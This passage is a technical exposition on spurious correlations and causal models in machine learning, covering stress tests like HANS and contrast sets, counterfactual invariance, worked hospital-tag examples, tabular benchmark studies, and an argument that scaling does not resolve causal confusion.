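Some of what BERT learned carried over to new sentence types, so it had not merely memorised templates. But it also picked up new shortcuts. When the added examples included only one kind of passive sentence, it gave the answer for that kind to the other kind too. When they included neither "unless" nor "because", it rejected nearly every conclusion drawn from a clause beginning with either word, including the correct ones. Accuracy on the "because" sentences fell from 100% to 3%, a failure that neither the MNLI score nor a test on familiar templates would have revealed.

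Another research group's sentences compared two animals or people. On those where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. A stress test is therefore much better evidence when training leaves out whole types of case, not just individual examples.

### Edits that change the right answer

Switching the tag should leave a prediction unchanged. A tester can also change the causal feature and leave any correlates alone, and then the prediction should change. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, did this for ten language datasets. For each dataset, experts, in most cases the people who had built it, made small edits to test examples, usually changing the right answer. An example and its edited versions form a contrast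 set. A model's consistency is the percentage of sets in which it gets every version right, including the original, so a model fails a set if its prediction stays the same after an edit that changes the answer.

For four of the datasets, the researchers also tested each other on examples edited by someone else. The scores are out of 100, but the measure differs between datasets.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
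|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a text refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The models' scores fell more than people's on every dataset. On Quoref, however, people's scores fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model, so the edits probably made some of those questions harder for anyone.

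The most striking case was a program that analyses grammar. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs with "ate", but if "forks" is changed to "meatballs", the phrase belongs with "spaghetti". The program scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, but its consistency on such pairs was only 17.3%, because it nearly always kept its first choice whatever followed "with". Gardner and colleagues doubt that an ordinary test set would have exposed this, since a three-word sequence such as "ate spaghetti with" rarely occurs twice.

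Edited examples can also serve as training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. They then trained a Bi-LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions.

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
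|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Training on both sets works like balancing the groups. If horror films mostly get bad reviews, the word "horror" predicts a bad review in the original data and a good one in the revised versions, so it predicts neither in the combined data. The workers only had to know what makes a review positive, not that genre was a correlate. The combined data also has twice as many examples, which could explain the small gain on the original reviews, but not the rise from 55.7% to 92.0% on the revised ones.

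BERT's accuracy fell less on the revised film reviews, but on natural language inference it fell by more than 30 points when workers had rewritten the premise. A network given only the hypothesis correctly classified 69% of the original pairs, even though the label is supposed to depend on the premise too. After training on the combined data, such a network did hardly better than guessing, so the revisions had removed most of the correlation between the hypothesis alone and the label.

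It is less clear that training on edited examples helps elsewhere. Two workers revised each review, and their edits overlapped by only about a quarter on average, so any one revision covers just part of what makes a review positive. A 2020 study by Huang, Liu and Bowman found that revised inference pairs did not improve generalisation compared with unaugmented data. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They used a language model to write looser, more natural revisions, which improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than the manual revisions. But a looser revision changes more than one thing, so it is less useful for identifying which feature a model relies on.

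### What should the tester change?

A tester must suspect that the model relies on the tag before thinking to switch it. McCoy and colleagues had reasons to suspect lexical overlap, but a network that passes HANS may rely on a correlate that nobody has thought of. Edits that change the right answer reduce this problem, because the tester needs to know the causal feature but not every correlate. The problem remains, however, because nobody can make every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near an example but cannot confirm that it is right.

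*UNMASK* (2026) automates some of the guessing by searching a dataset for candidate shortcuts, including combinations such as the relative length of premise and hypothesis, and testing them statistically. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, ordinary BERT got 9.5% right. BERT trained to discount the shortcuts UNMASK found got 54.3% right, compared with about 40% for simpler search methods. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because UNMASK's result had a standard deviation of 18.9 points over three runs and the simpler methods had only one run each. The search can find only the kinds of feature that its designers let it express.

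A model may also fail on an edited example because the example is unnatural, not because the model relies on a correlate. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) illustrates this with newer language models. It deletes all the nouns from sentence pairs and measures how much of each model's accuracy above chance remains. The comparison includes RoBERTa, an older network similar to BERT, which had additional training for the task. RTE and ANLI are two other inference datasets.

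| Model | MNLI accuracy, unaltered | Kept without nouns: MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72% | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 48% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 37% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 17% | 23% |

With the nouns deleted from MNLI, the newer models kept a smaller share of their advantage over guessing than RoBERTa did, but still between a third and just over half. On RTE, two of them kept a larger share than RoBERTa. These figures do not measure shortcuts alone, since some pairs may be solvable without nouns, and a model may have memorised examples from a public dataset. The deletions also distorted the measurement. One model gave its most frequent answer to 38% of the unaltered MNLI pairs and to 65% of the pairs without nouns. It kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for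 this bias towards one answer.

Other recent evidence is also indirect, and none of it settles whether the newest models still rely on lexical overlap. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that large language models tended to do better at inferences about metaphors when the two sentences shared more wording. This is a correlation across examples, not the result of an edit, and pairs with less shared wording may be harder for other reasons. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) still describes HANS as challenging for networks with additional training on the task. Its baseline networks answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS examples. When the researchers also supplied a formal description of each sentence's meaning, the networks answered "not entailment" for about 87%. A network that mostly answers "not entailment" would do well on the half of HANS where the shortcuts fail and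 badly on the other half, so a tester needs to look at both.

### Counterfactual invariance

Good edits are hard to produce for many features. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, therefore ask how to train a model that would pass a contrastive test when nobody has any edited examples. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre when the label is its rating. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

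f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, except perhaps in cases that have zero probability.

Nobody can observe the same review written about two genres, so this equation is impossible to check directly. But it implies conditions that ordinary data can refute, and these depend on the causal direction:

- If the label causes the input, predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label: f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
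- If the input causes the label, and a common cause links the label with Z, predictions must be independent of Z across all examples: f(X) ⊥ Z.

In a further case, the input causes the label, but the link with Z comes from how examples entered the dataset. Under an additional assumption, the condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

Two variants of the hospital example show why the causal direction matters. In the first, illness causes a rash, and the staff tag patients for being ill, with the same probabilities as in the original example. The causal rule predicts illness from the rash. In the second, exposure and a crowded ward each contribute to illness, and the staff tag everyone from the crowded ward, as in the earlier example where balancing failed. The causal rule predicts illness from exposure. Neither rule uses the tag, so both are counterfactually invariant to it. The table shows how often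 each rule predicts illness.

| | Tagged | Not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rash rule, all patients | 74% | 26% |
| Rash rule, ill patients | 80% | 80% |
| Exposure rule, all patients | 50% | 50% |
| Exposure rule, ill patients | 64% | 83% |

The rash rule predicts illness equally often with and without a tag only among patients with the same label, while the exposure rule does so only across all patients. A developer who enforced the wrong condition would reject the right rule. In the rash variant, for example, a rule that uses only the rash cannot meet the condition for all patients unless it gives everyone the same answer. A more useful model could meet it only by using the tag to cancel the difference between tagged and untagged patients.

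Veitch and colleagues saw this happen when they trained BERT to tell from an Amazon review whether the product was clothing, using data in which the category was associated with the review's sentiment. Here the label causes the input, because the category influences the text. As a stress test, they swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. Penalizing violations of the matching condition during training made the predictions less sensitive to the swaps, while penalizing violations of the other condition made them more sensitive than with no penalty. When the label was the number of "helpful" votes, which the text causes, the matching penalty was the one for dependence across all examples.

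Models with the matching penalty scored slightly lower on data like the training data, but their scores fell less when the association with sentiment changed. In the task with helpful votes, the model without a penalty did worse than chance when the association reversed strongly enough.

According to the theory, a developer can sometimes use held-out loss to choose among counterfactually invariant models. If two environments have the same mix of labels and differ only in the non-causal association between Z and the label, and at least one of several further assumptions holds, then the invariant model with the lowest risk in one environment also has the lowest risk of any invariant model in the other.

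Restricting the comparison this way is the hard part. A model can meet the independence condition and still change its predictions when someone edits Z, so the penalty does not guarantee invariance. Requiring invariance can also discard useful information. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more helpful reviews, but a model that must ignore enthusiasm cannot use the extra length. The developer also has to know the causal direction before choosing the penalty.

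### Randomising the feature in the world

An experiment can show whether S causes illness or results from it. Suppose the first hospital hands out tags by coin toss and records who falls ill. For comparison, consider a hypothetical version in which it does the same with contaminated blankets. The table shows the accuracy of the two rules when S is a tag that results from illness and when S is a blanket that causes it.

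| | S is the tag | S is the blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records, rule that follows S | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary records, rule that follows C | 80% | 80% |
| S assigned at random, rule that follows S | 50% | 90% |
| S assigned at random, rule that follows C | 80% | 80% |

The randomised data can distinguish the two cases, unlike the ordinary records or edited versions of them, because assigning S by coin toss removes any influence of illness on S.

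If a developer splits the randomised data into training and test sets, the held-out score can rank causal claims. For example, one claim might be that S raises the chance of illness from 10% to 90%, and a rival claim that S has no effect and the chance is always 50%. With random tags, the first claim has a log loss of 1.74 bits and the second 1 bit, so the claim of no effect scores better. With random blankets, the losses are 0.47 bits and 1 bit, so the claim of an effect scores better. The problem with the usual held-out score is therefore the source of the data, not the practice of holding some of it out.

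This test also avoids unnatural inputs, since every record describes a real patient. But it may be unethical, as it was in the pneumonia project, and it can only rank claims about the randomised feature. The rule that follows C scores 80% whether C is a cause of illness (exposure) or an effect of it (a rash).

The same reasoning applies to methods that learn full structural models. In *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019), Gentzel and colleagues call the field's evaluation techniques "somewhat primitive" and argue for using real data to test such methods on the effects of interventions. In the published NeurIPS reviews (2019), one reviewer agreed that researchers needed to heed this point but objected that statisticians had already made it.

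A common alternative is to compare the learned causal graph with the true one and count the wrong arrows. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (Garant, 2016) found that these counts often correspond poorly to how accurately a model predicts the effects of interventions. In the running example, adding a needless arrow from exposure to the tag and reversing the arrow between illness and the tag each count as one mistake. With enough data, the added arrow changes no prediction about any intervention, but the reversed arrow raises the predicted chance of illness after do(S = 1) from 50% to 90%.

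## Whether the causal model is the better one to choose

The tag does not cause illness, but the tag rule may still be the better one for a hospital to use. Suppose the staff of a third hospital hand out red tags slightly less carefully than those at the first, so that the tag agrees with illness in 85% of cases instead of 90%. The tag rule is correct for 85% of patients there, and the exposure rule for 80%. The correlational model is still the better predictor despite the shift in distribution.

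The table shows how two models fitted in the first hospital perform as the tag becomes less reliable. One uses only exposure, and the other uses both exposure and the tag. The second model's yes-or-no predictions are the same as the tag rule's. Log loss is in bits, and lower is better.

| Tag agrees with illness | Accuracy, exposure only | Accuracy, both | Log loss, exposure only | Log loss, both |
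|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (first hospital) | 80% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 85% (third hospital) | 80% | 85% | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 80% | 75% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 80% | 70% | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 10% (second hospital) | 80% | 10% | 0.72 | 2.18 |

As before, the causal model is more accurate when the tag agrees with illness less than 80% of the time, but it has the lower log loss only when agreement is below about 74%. A developer who doesn't know where the model will be used has to weigh the small gain the tag rule is likely to bring against the possibility of a large loss. If the next hospital will resemble either the second or the third, the tag rule has the higher expected accuracy only when the chance that it resembles the second is below 1 in 15.

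### The smallest worst case

The usual theoretical argument for causal models ignores such chances and looks at the worst case. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, restate a 2018 result by the statistician Nicolai Meinshausen. It compares predictors by their highest expected loss over all the distributions Q that someone could produce by setting the features to any values:

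θ_causal = argmin over θ of sup over Q of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here θ stands for the predictor's coefficients, and θ_causal for those in the label's own structural equation. The predictor that uses only the direct causes, with those coefficients, has the smallest worst case. The result rests on three assumptions:

- The recorded features include every direct cause of the label.
- The process that produces the label from its causes is the same in every environment.
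- Environments differ only through interventions on the features, which may be arbitrarily large.

A linear example shows why. Let Y := aC + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ², and let the predictor be uC + vS. If someone sets C to c and S to s, the expected squared error is

((a − u)c − vs)² + σ²

Large values of c and s can make this arbitrarily large unless u = a and v = 0. The causal predictor's error is σ² however the features are changed.

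In the running example, the worst intervention for the tag rule is to expose every patient and remove every tag. Then 80% of patients fall ill, but the tag rule predicts that everyone is well, so it is right about only 20%. The exposure rule is right about 80% under any setting of exposure and tags. No other rule can guarantee more, because a tag set by intervention carries no information about illness.

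Even the smallest worst-case loss can be high. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, the writer's intention produces the image, so the label has no direct causes among the pixels. The predictor with the smallest worst-case loss therefore ignores the image and always gives the same answer. This is the right choice if every pixel can be changed arbitrarily, but digit classifiers rarely face such changes. Nastl and Hardt also point out, citing earlier work, that another predictor can have a much smaller error when the interventions are mild. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in new environments only after a strong shift.

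The guarantee can fail when a cause is missing from the records. In the crowded-ward example, crowding contributes to illness and determines who gets a tag, but nobody records it. When half the patients come from crowded wards, 70% of exposed patients fall ill. In a hospital where 90% of patients come from crowded wards, 86% of exposed patients fall ill, but a model that uses only exposure still predicts 70%. A model that also uses the tag predicts 90% for exposed patients with a tag and 50% for those without one. These predictions are correct in both hospitals because the tag indicates who comes from a crowded ward, even though it doesn't cause illness.

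### Low regret across many shifts

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) judges a decision-maker by its regret. A policy's regret in an environment is how much lower its expected utility is than that of the best policy for that environment. Low regret in many environments therefore requires adapting to each of them.

The shifts considered here are local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. For example, an intervention might set the variable to a constant, add a constant to it or reverse it. A mixture applies several such interventions, each with a given probability. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain.

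Richens and Everitt prove that the optimal policies for all these shifts are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for finding low-regret policies.

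The proof uses the mixtures at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent must guess whether a patient is ill without seeing the record. With probability q, someone exposes the patient, and otherwise someone makes sure the patient is well. If exposure leads to illness in 80% of cases, the chance of illness is 0.8q, so an optimal agent switches its guess from "well" to "ill" when q passes 0.625. An observer who doesn't know the 80% rate can calculate it from the switch, as 0.5/0.625.

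The same trick separates the tag from the contaminated blanket, which is impossible using the ordinary records alone. If someone gives the patient a tag with probability q, the chance of illness is 0.5q, so "ill" is never the better guess. With the blanket, the chance is 0.9q, so "ill" becomes the better guess once q exceeds about 0.56.

This theorem is about full structural models, and it gives no reason to prefer a predictor that leaves correlates out, as the exposure rule does. The second hospital differs from the first by a local intervention that reverses the tag. The best rule there predicts illness for every patient without a tag and is right 90% of the time, so the exposure rule has a regret of 10 points in both hospitals. To have low regret, an agent must keep using the tag and interpret it differently in each hospital.

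The result also does not guarantee that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn the causal structure from training data that cannot identify it, and so cannot achieve this kind of robustness. An agent that copes with only a few shifts may need much less causal knowledge. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which excludes the driving network whose own braking turns on the brake light, although Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the result to such cases.

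### Sixteen tasks with real records

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help under the shifts that occur in ordinary tables of data. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task came with several environments. In the diabetes task, for example, the environments were groups of people of different races. For each task, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features after consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner:

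- A causal feature almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The arguably causal features include all of these, as well as features that may both affect the label and be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect it.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the label, and the reverse is hard to argue for.

In the diabetes task, they classed education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase a patient's weight. High blood pressure was anti-causal. The table gives the number of features in four of the tasks.

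| Task | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

They trained about 42,000 models of many types on these sets of features and chose the settings by validation accuracy in the original environments. The results favoured using everything:

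- Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the original and the new environments in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error.
- In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.
- Accuracy fell significantly less between environments for models with all the features than for models with causal features in seven tasks. The causal features had the smaller fall only for deaths in hospital, where the models simply predicted the most common label.
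- Adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had any.

Selecting by validation accuracy cannot explain this result, because a model given only causal features has no correlates to use. A single misclassified feature does not seem to be responsible either. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Subsets did better than the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those subsets all lacked the feature for the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause of the answer. Methods that automatically search for invariant or causal features did not help either.

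Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all the features works because, when environments contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This requires a further condition, since the first two hospitals contain the same kinds of patients in different proportions but have different best classifiers. It holds if the proportions change only with the features, so that P(Y | X) stays the same, or if the features completely determine the label. Many tabular datasets may come close enough to one of these conditions.

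### Were the causal features stable?

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the three tasks in which causal features had done worst compared with all features. Nastl and Hardt had published measurements of how much each feature's relationship with the label changed between environments. That relationship changed the most for many of the features they had called causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal features.

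Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or unrecorded variables affected both the features and the label. In either case, the experiments would show little about the theory, because its assumptions failed. Nastl and Hardt largely agree, since they accept the theory and doubt only that real data meet its conditions. They add that causal effects often vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

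The reply also leaves developers with a practical problem, because a method that needs the true and complete set of causes is of little use if they can't find them. Nastl and Hardt chose their features carefully and with expert help, and most developers would not do better.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the label was

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

with x as the causal feature and r as a set of other features. In training, s was 1. A linear model with all the features did better than one with only x when s was still 1 in testing, and worse when s was −1. Read as a structural equation, this would make r a cause whose effect changes, so the simulation is really about stable and unstable features.

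It is easy to work out what happens between these two values. Suppose that x and r are independent, r has mean zero, the noise has variance 1, and r adds B to the variance of y in training. With unlimited training data, the expected squared errors are

- all features: 1 + (1 − s)²B
- only x: 1 + s²B

However large B is, the model with all the features is better whenever s is above ½, meaning that the unstable features keep more than half their influence on the label.

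### Accuracy on the line

Other evidence suggests that developers can often trust the ordinary held-out score. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data against its accuracy on data from another distribution. With both axes rescaled, the points often lay close to a straight line.

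| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

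Changing a model's settings, its training time or the amount of training data usually moved it along the line. The models lost accuracy on the new data, but those that scored best on the old data generally scored best on the new data too. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) therefore call the pattern useful for model selection.

One exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the task is to recognise breast cancer and the new images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. Damien Teney and colleagues published further counterexamples in 2022, in which a higher held-out score did not mean better performance on data unlike the training data.

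The running example can produce a straight line in either direction. Consider models that follow the tag for a random share w of patients and exposure for the rest. Their expected accuracy, in per cent, is:

- first hospital: 80 + 10w
- third hospital: 80 + 5w
- second hospital: 80 − 70w

When the third hospital is the new one, each gain in held-out accuracy at the first hospital comes with a gain half as large at the new one. When the second hospital is the new one, each gain comes with a loss seven times as large. A strong positive correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy in the new environment therefore suggests that, under that shift, whatever improves the held-out score also helps in the new environment, even if part of it is a correlate rather than a cause.

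Salaudeen and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that many benchmarks are poor tests of reliance on correlates. They derive conditions under which a shift reliably tests whether a model relies on harmful correlates, and show that such a shift should not produce a strong positive correlation. Most popular benchmarks do produce one, so they cannot show whether removing correlates would help. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the satellite-image test set, for example, consists of pictures taken several years later and does not reverse the correlations found in training.

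Pooling can also hide a harmful shift, as it did when eight ordinary hospitals outweighed one that reversed the tag. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for such cases and found coherent subsets of the new data on which the positive correlation broke down, although it held for the data as a whole. Such a search could pick out some examples by chance, so it matters that the examples in a subset have something recognisable in common.

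The ranking changes when researchers deliberately reverse a correlate. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that ERM and the established alternatives scored no more than 10.5% in the hardest environment of Coloured MNIST, while its own method scored 69.7%. But *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that specialised methods improved significantly on ERM only when the correlate in training was extremely strong. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the artificial correlate.

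These results show that correlates can do great harm, but researchers created most of the reversals themselves, so the results don't show how often a hospital or a bank will encounter one. The benchmarks with straight lines cannot show that either, because their makers did not sample environments in proportion to how often developers encounter them.

### Looking for causes in yeast

Causal knowledge can be used to predict a label in a new environment or to decide what to change. Biologists can test the second use directly by switching off (knocking out) one gene and measuring how the activity of the others responds. A yeast dataset published by Patrick Kemmeren and colleagues in 2014 covers 6,170 genes and contains 1,479 such experiments, along with 262 samples in which nobody intervened.

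Earlier studies had used these data to compare causal methods with Lasso, a form of linear regression that gives most features a weight of zero. Each method ranked pairs of genes by how likely the first was to affect the second. A pair counted as correct if knocking out the first gene pushed the second outside the range seen in the untouched samples. The causal methods seemed to predict better than Lasso. *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* (Long and Ha, 2021) reconstructs the comparison. In it, the top five scored predictions of invariant causal prediction were all correct, although only about 6% of the tested pairs were real effects.

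Long and Ha noticed that the method often ranked both directions of the same pair highly. Its first choice was that one gene affected another, and its third choice was the reverse. Usually only one direction had been tested, because the experimenters had knocked out genes that they already suspected of regulating others. So if a method ranked both directions highly, the correct one was more likely to be scored, and the wrong one did not lower the method's score.

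To remove this advantage, Long and Ha scored only the about 2.2 million pairs in which both genes had been knocked out. Every method did much worse, and invariant causal prediction came last. Another causal method, the causal Dantzig, stayed ahead of Lasso because of just three correct predictions.

They then simulated similar experiments in which they knew the true causes. When the target gene had one cause and one effect, Lasso ranked the cause first every time if the cause was more strongly correlated with the target, and never if the effect was. In the runs where the effect was more strongly correlated, the causal Dantzig found the cause 35% to 46% of the time, and invariant causal prediction did no better than shuffling Lasso's choices at random.

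The causal methods failed to find causes in these experiments, but that doesn't make the best correlate a good variable to intervene on. In the harder simulations, a biologist who used Lasso to choose what to alter would have picked an effect of the target gene every time, and altering it would have left the target gene unchanged.

### Choosing for a particular use

A developer may have a few labelled cases from the place where the model will work. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines how to combine those cases with plentiful data from elsewhere and incomplete causal knowledge. Its example is predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. The causes of the disease should predict it equally well in both. One symptom depends on skin tone, so the developer leaves it out, but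 another may or may not be stable across the two populations. The developer can use a model with only the causes or add the second symptom. If that symptom is stable, the larger model predicts better, even though a symptom is not a cause.

For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labelled target cases needed to benefit from a list of M candidates is roughly proportional to

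log M / Δ

where Δ is the gap in target loss between the best candidate and its rivals. Even with only two candidates and unlimited data from elsewhere, no method can reliably manage with far fewer. Their procedure also compares the candidates with a model trained only on the target cases, and falls back on that model if all the candidates look much worse. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

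The hospitals follow the same pattern. Five labelled patients from the second hospital are enough to identify the exposure rule as the better one about 99 times in 100. In the third hospital, a developer needs about 300 patients to identify the tag rule as the better one with 95% confidence, but choosing the wrong rule there lowers accuracy by only 5 points. A developer who can collect even a few local cases is therefore well protected against a reversal and doesn't need to give up the tag in advance.

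Without local cases, the decision depends on which changes are likely. The correlational model is the better choice if the correlates will probably weaken only a little, or if they stand in for causes that nobody recorded. The causal model is better if a correlate may reverse or disappear, errors in the worst environment matter more than average accuracy, and the developer has good reason to believe that all the causes were recorded. The results from the 16 tasks suggest that this last condition is hard to meet in ordinary tables of personal data.

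Acting on a model's output can itself cause a large shift, as sending asthmatics home would have done. Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where recent research suggests causal methods could help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths in a hospital that changes its clinical information system.

The tag rule's better predictions in the third hospital are no reason to choose it for deciding what to change, because only preventing exposure would lower anyone's risk of illness.

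## Whether larger models and more varied data remove the problem

Most of the models discussed so far had data from only a few environments. Large language models train on text from a huge number of sources, and one might expect that much variety to expose any correlate that holds in only some of them. Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, argue that it will not. The scaling hypothesis is that the steady gains from more data, more computing power and larger models will continue. Their argument, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, has five steps:

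1. Developers train large models by ERM on a fixed, pooled collection of data.
2. The input leaves out some of the causes of what the model has to predict.
3. The relation between input and label depends on those causes, so it differs between environments.
4. ERM therefore learns an average relation, which is right only where the missing causes are as common as they are in the pool.
5. Developers then use the models to act, and those actions create conditions that the pool did not contain.

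### Shorts and ice cream

In their example, a model sees whether a person is wearing shorts (X) and predicts whether that person will buy an ice cream (Y). It does not see whether the sun is out (Z). People in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time in sunshine and 25% of the time otherwise. If a share s of the shorts-wearing happens in sunshine, then

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 − s)

| Data | Shorts-wearing in sunshine | People in shorts who buy ice cream |
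|---|---|---|
| Sunny region | 80% | 77% |
| Cloudy region | 20% | 38% |
| Equal amounts from both | 50% | 57.5% |

A model trained in the sunny region estimates 77%, which is 39 points too high for the cloudy one. Adding an equal amount of data from the cloudy region changes the estimate to 57.5%, which is wrong for both regions. A billion more examples in the same proportions would only make the 57.5% estimate more precise.

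Kirk and Krueger's formula weights the two rates by how often the sun is out, P(Z = 1). The correct weight is how often the sun is out when people are wearing shorts, P(Z = 1 | X = 1). The two weights are equal only if people are as likely to wear shorts when the sun is out as when it isn't. The error doesn't affect the argument, because both weights depend on the climate.

Whether varied data stops ERM from using a correlate depends on the proportions in the pool. If a developer pools equal numbers of patients from the first two hospitals in the running example, the tag agrees with illness half the time, so ERM gives it no weight and uses exposure. In the earlier pool of nine hospitals, only one of which reversed the tag, ERM would still use the tag.

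The fifth step would matter even if the model predicted well in every region. Handing out free shorts probably wouldn't increase an ice cream seller's sales, and Kirk and Krueger suggest it could even reduce them, because shorts keep people cool. A later post, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, makes the same point in interventional notation. A model that interacts with people needs to predict P(X | do(A)), the consequences of its own action A, but it has learned to predict a static dataset.

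A language model acts whenever it writes. Kirk and Krueger describe earlier work on "delusions" in such models. During training, the earlier words of a text came from a human writer, who often had information the model lacked. When the model writes, the earlier words are its own, but it still treats them as evidence of what a human writer knew, so one early mistake can lead to more. The driving network that used its own brake light as a cue to brake had the same problem. The proposed remedy is to train the model to treat its earlier words as interventions. This requires a model of the environment and an expert who is available during training, which a fixed dataset does not provide.

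### Can a model infer the missing cause?

The second step is disputable, because a cause that is missing from the input may have left clues there. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a comment on the post, argues that a deep network can discover hidden variables, such as a common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. Another commenter gives the example of text from Reddit, some of which shows where it came from. A model could learn from those cases to estimate the source of the rest.

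In the hospital example, exposure and the tag agree for 74% of patients in the first hospital and 26% in the second. Suppose a model can read 11 other records from the same hospital before it makes a prediction, but isn't told which hospital it is or who was ill. If it guesses the first hospital when exposure and the tag agree in most of those records, it is right about 96% of the time. It can then follow the tag when it guesses the first hospital and reverse it when it guesses the second. This gives an accuracy of about 87% in both hospitals, compared with 80% for the exposure rule.

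Learning this would lower a model's held-out loss on the pooled data, and a larger model that can use more context could learn it better. The model would still be correlational, and in a third hospital that handed out tags at random, it would be right only half of the time.

The commenter pointed to Gregor Mendel, who discovered inherited factors long before anyone could alter them. The reply was that Mendel had needed interventions to discover them, and that a model trained on fixed data can hypothesise about hidden variables but can never know which are correct without environment labels or data from interventions. The claim about models seems too strong for prediction, since 11 unlabelled records are enough to identify the hospital. It is right about interventions, because the causal hierarchy theorem still applies however many hidden variables the model considers.

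### Causal knowledge in books

Another objection is that text states many causal facts outright, such as that the moon causes tides. One reader of the post said that people also learn most of their science from books rather than their own controlled experiments. Another replied that children learn what causation is by experimenting constantly, dropping things and testing their parents' limits.

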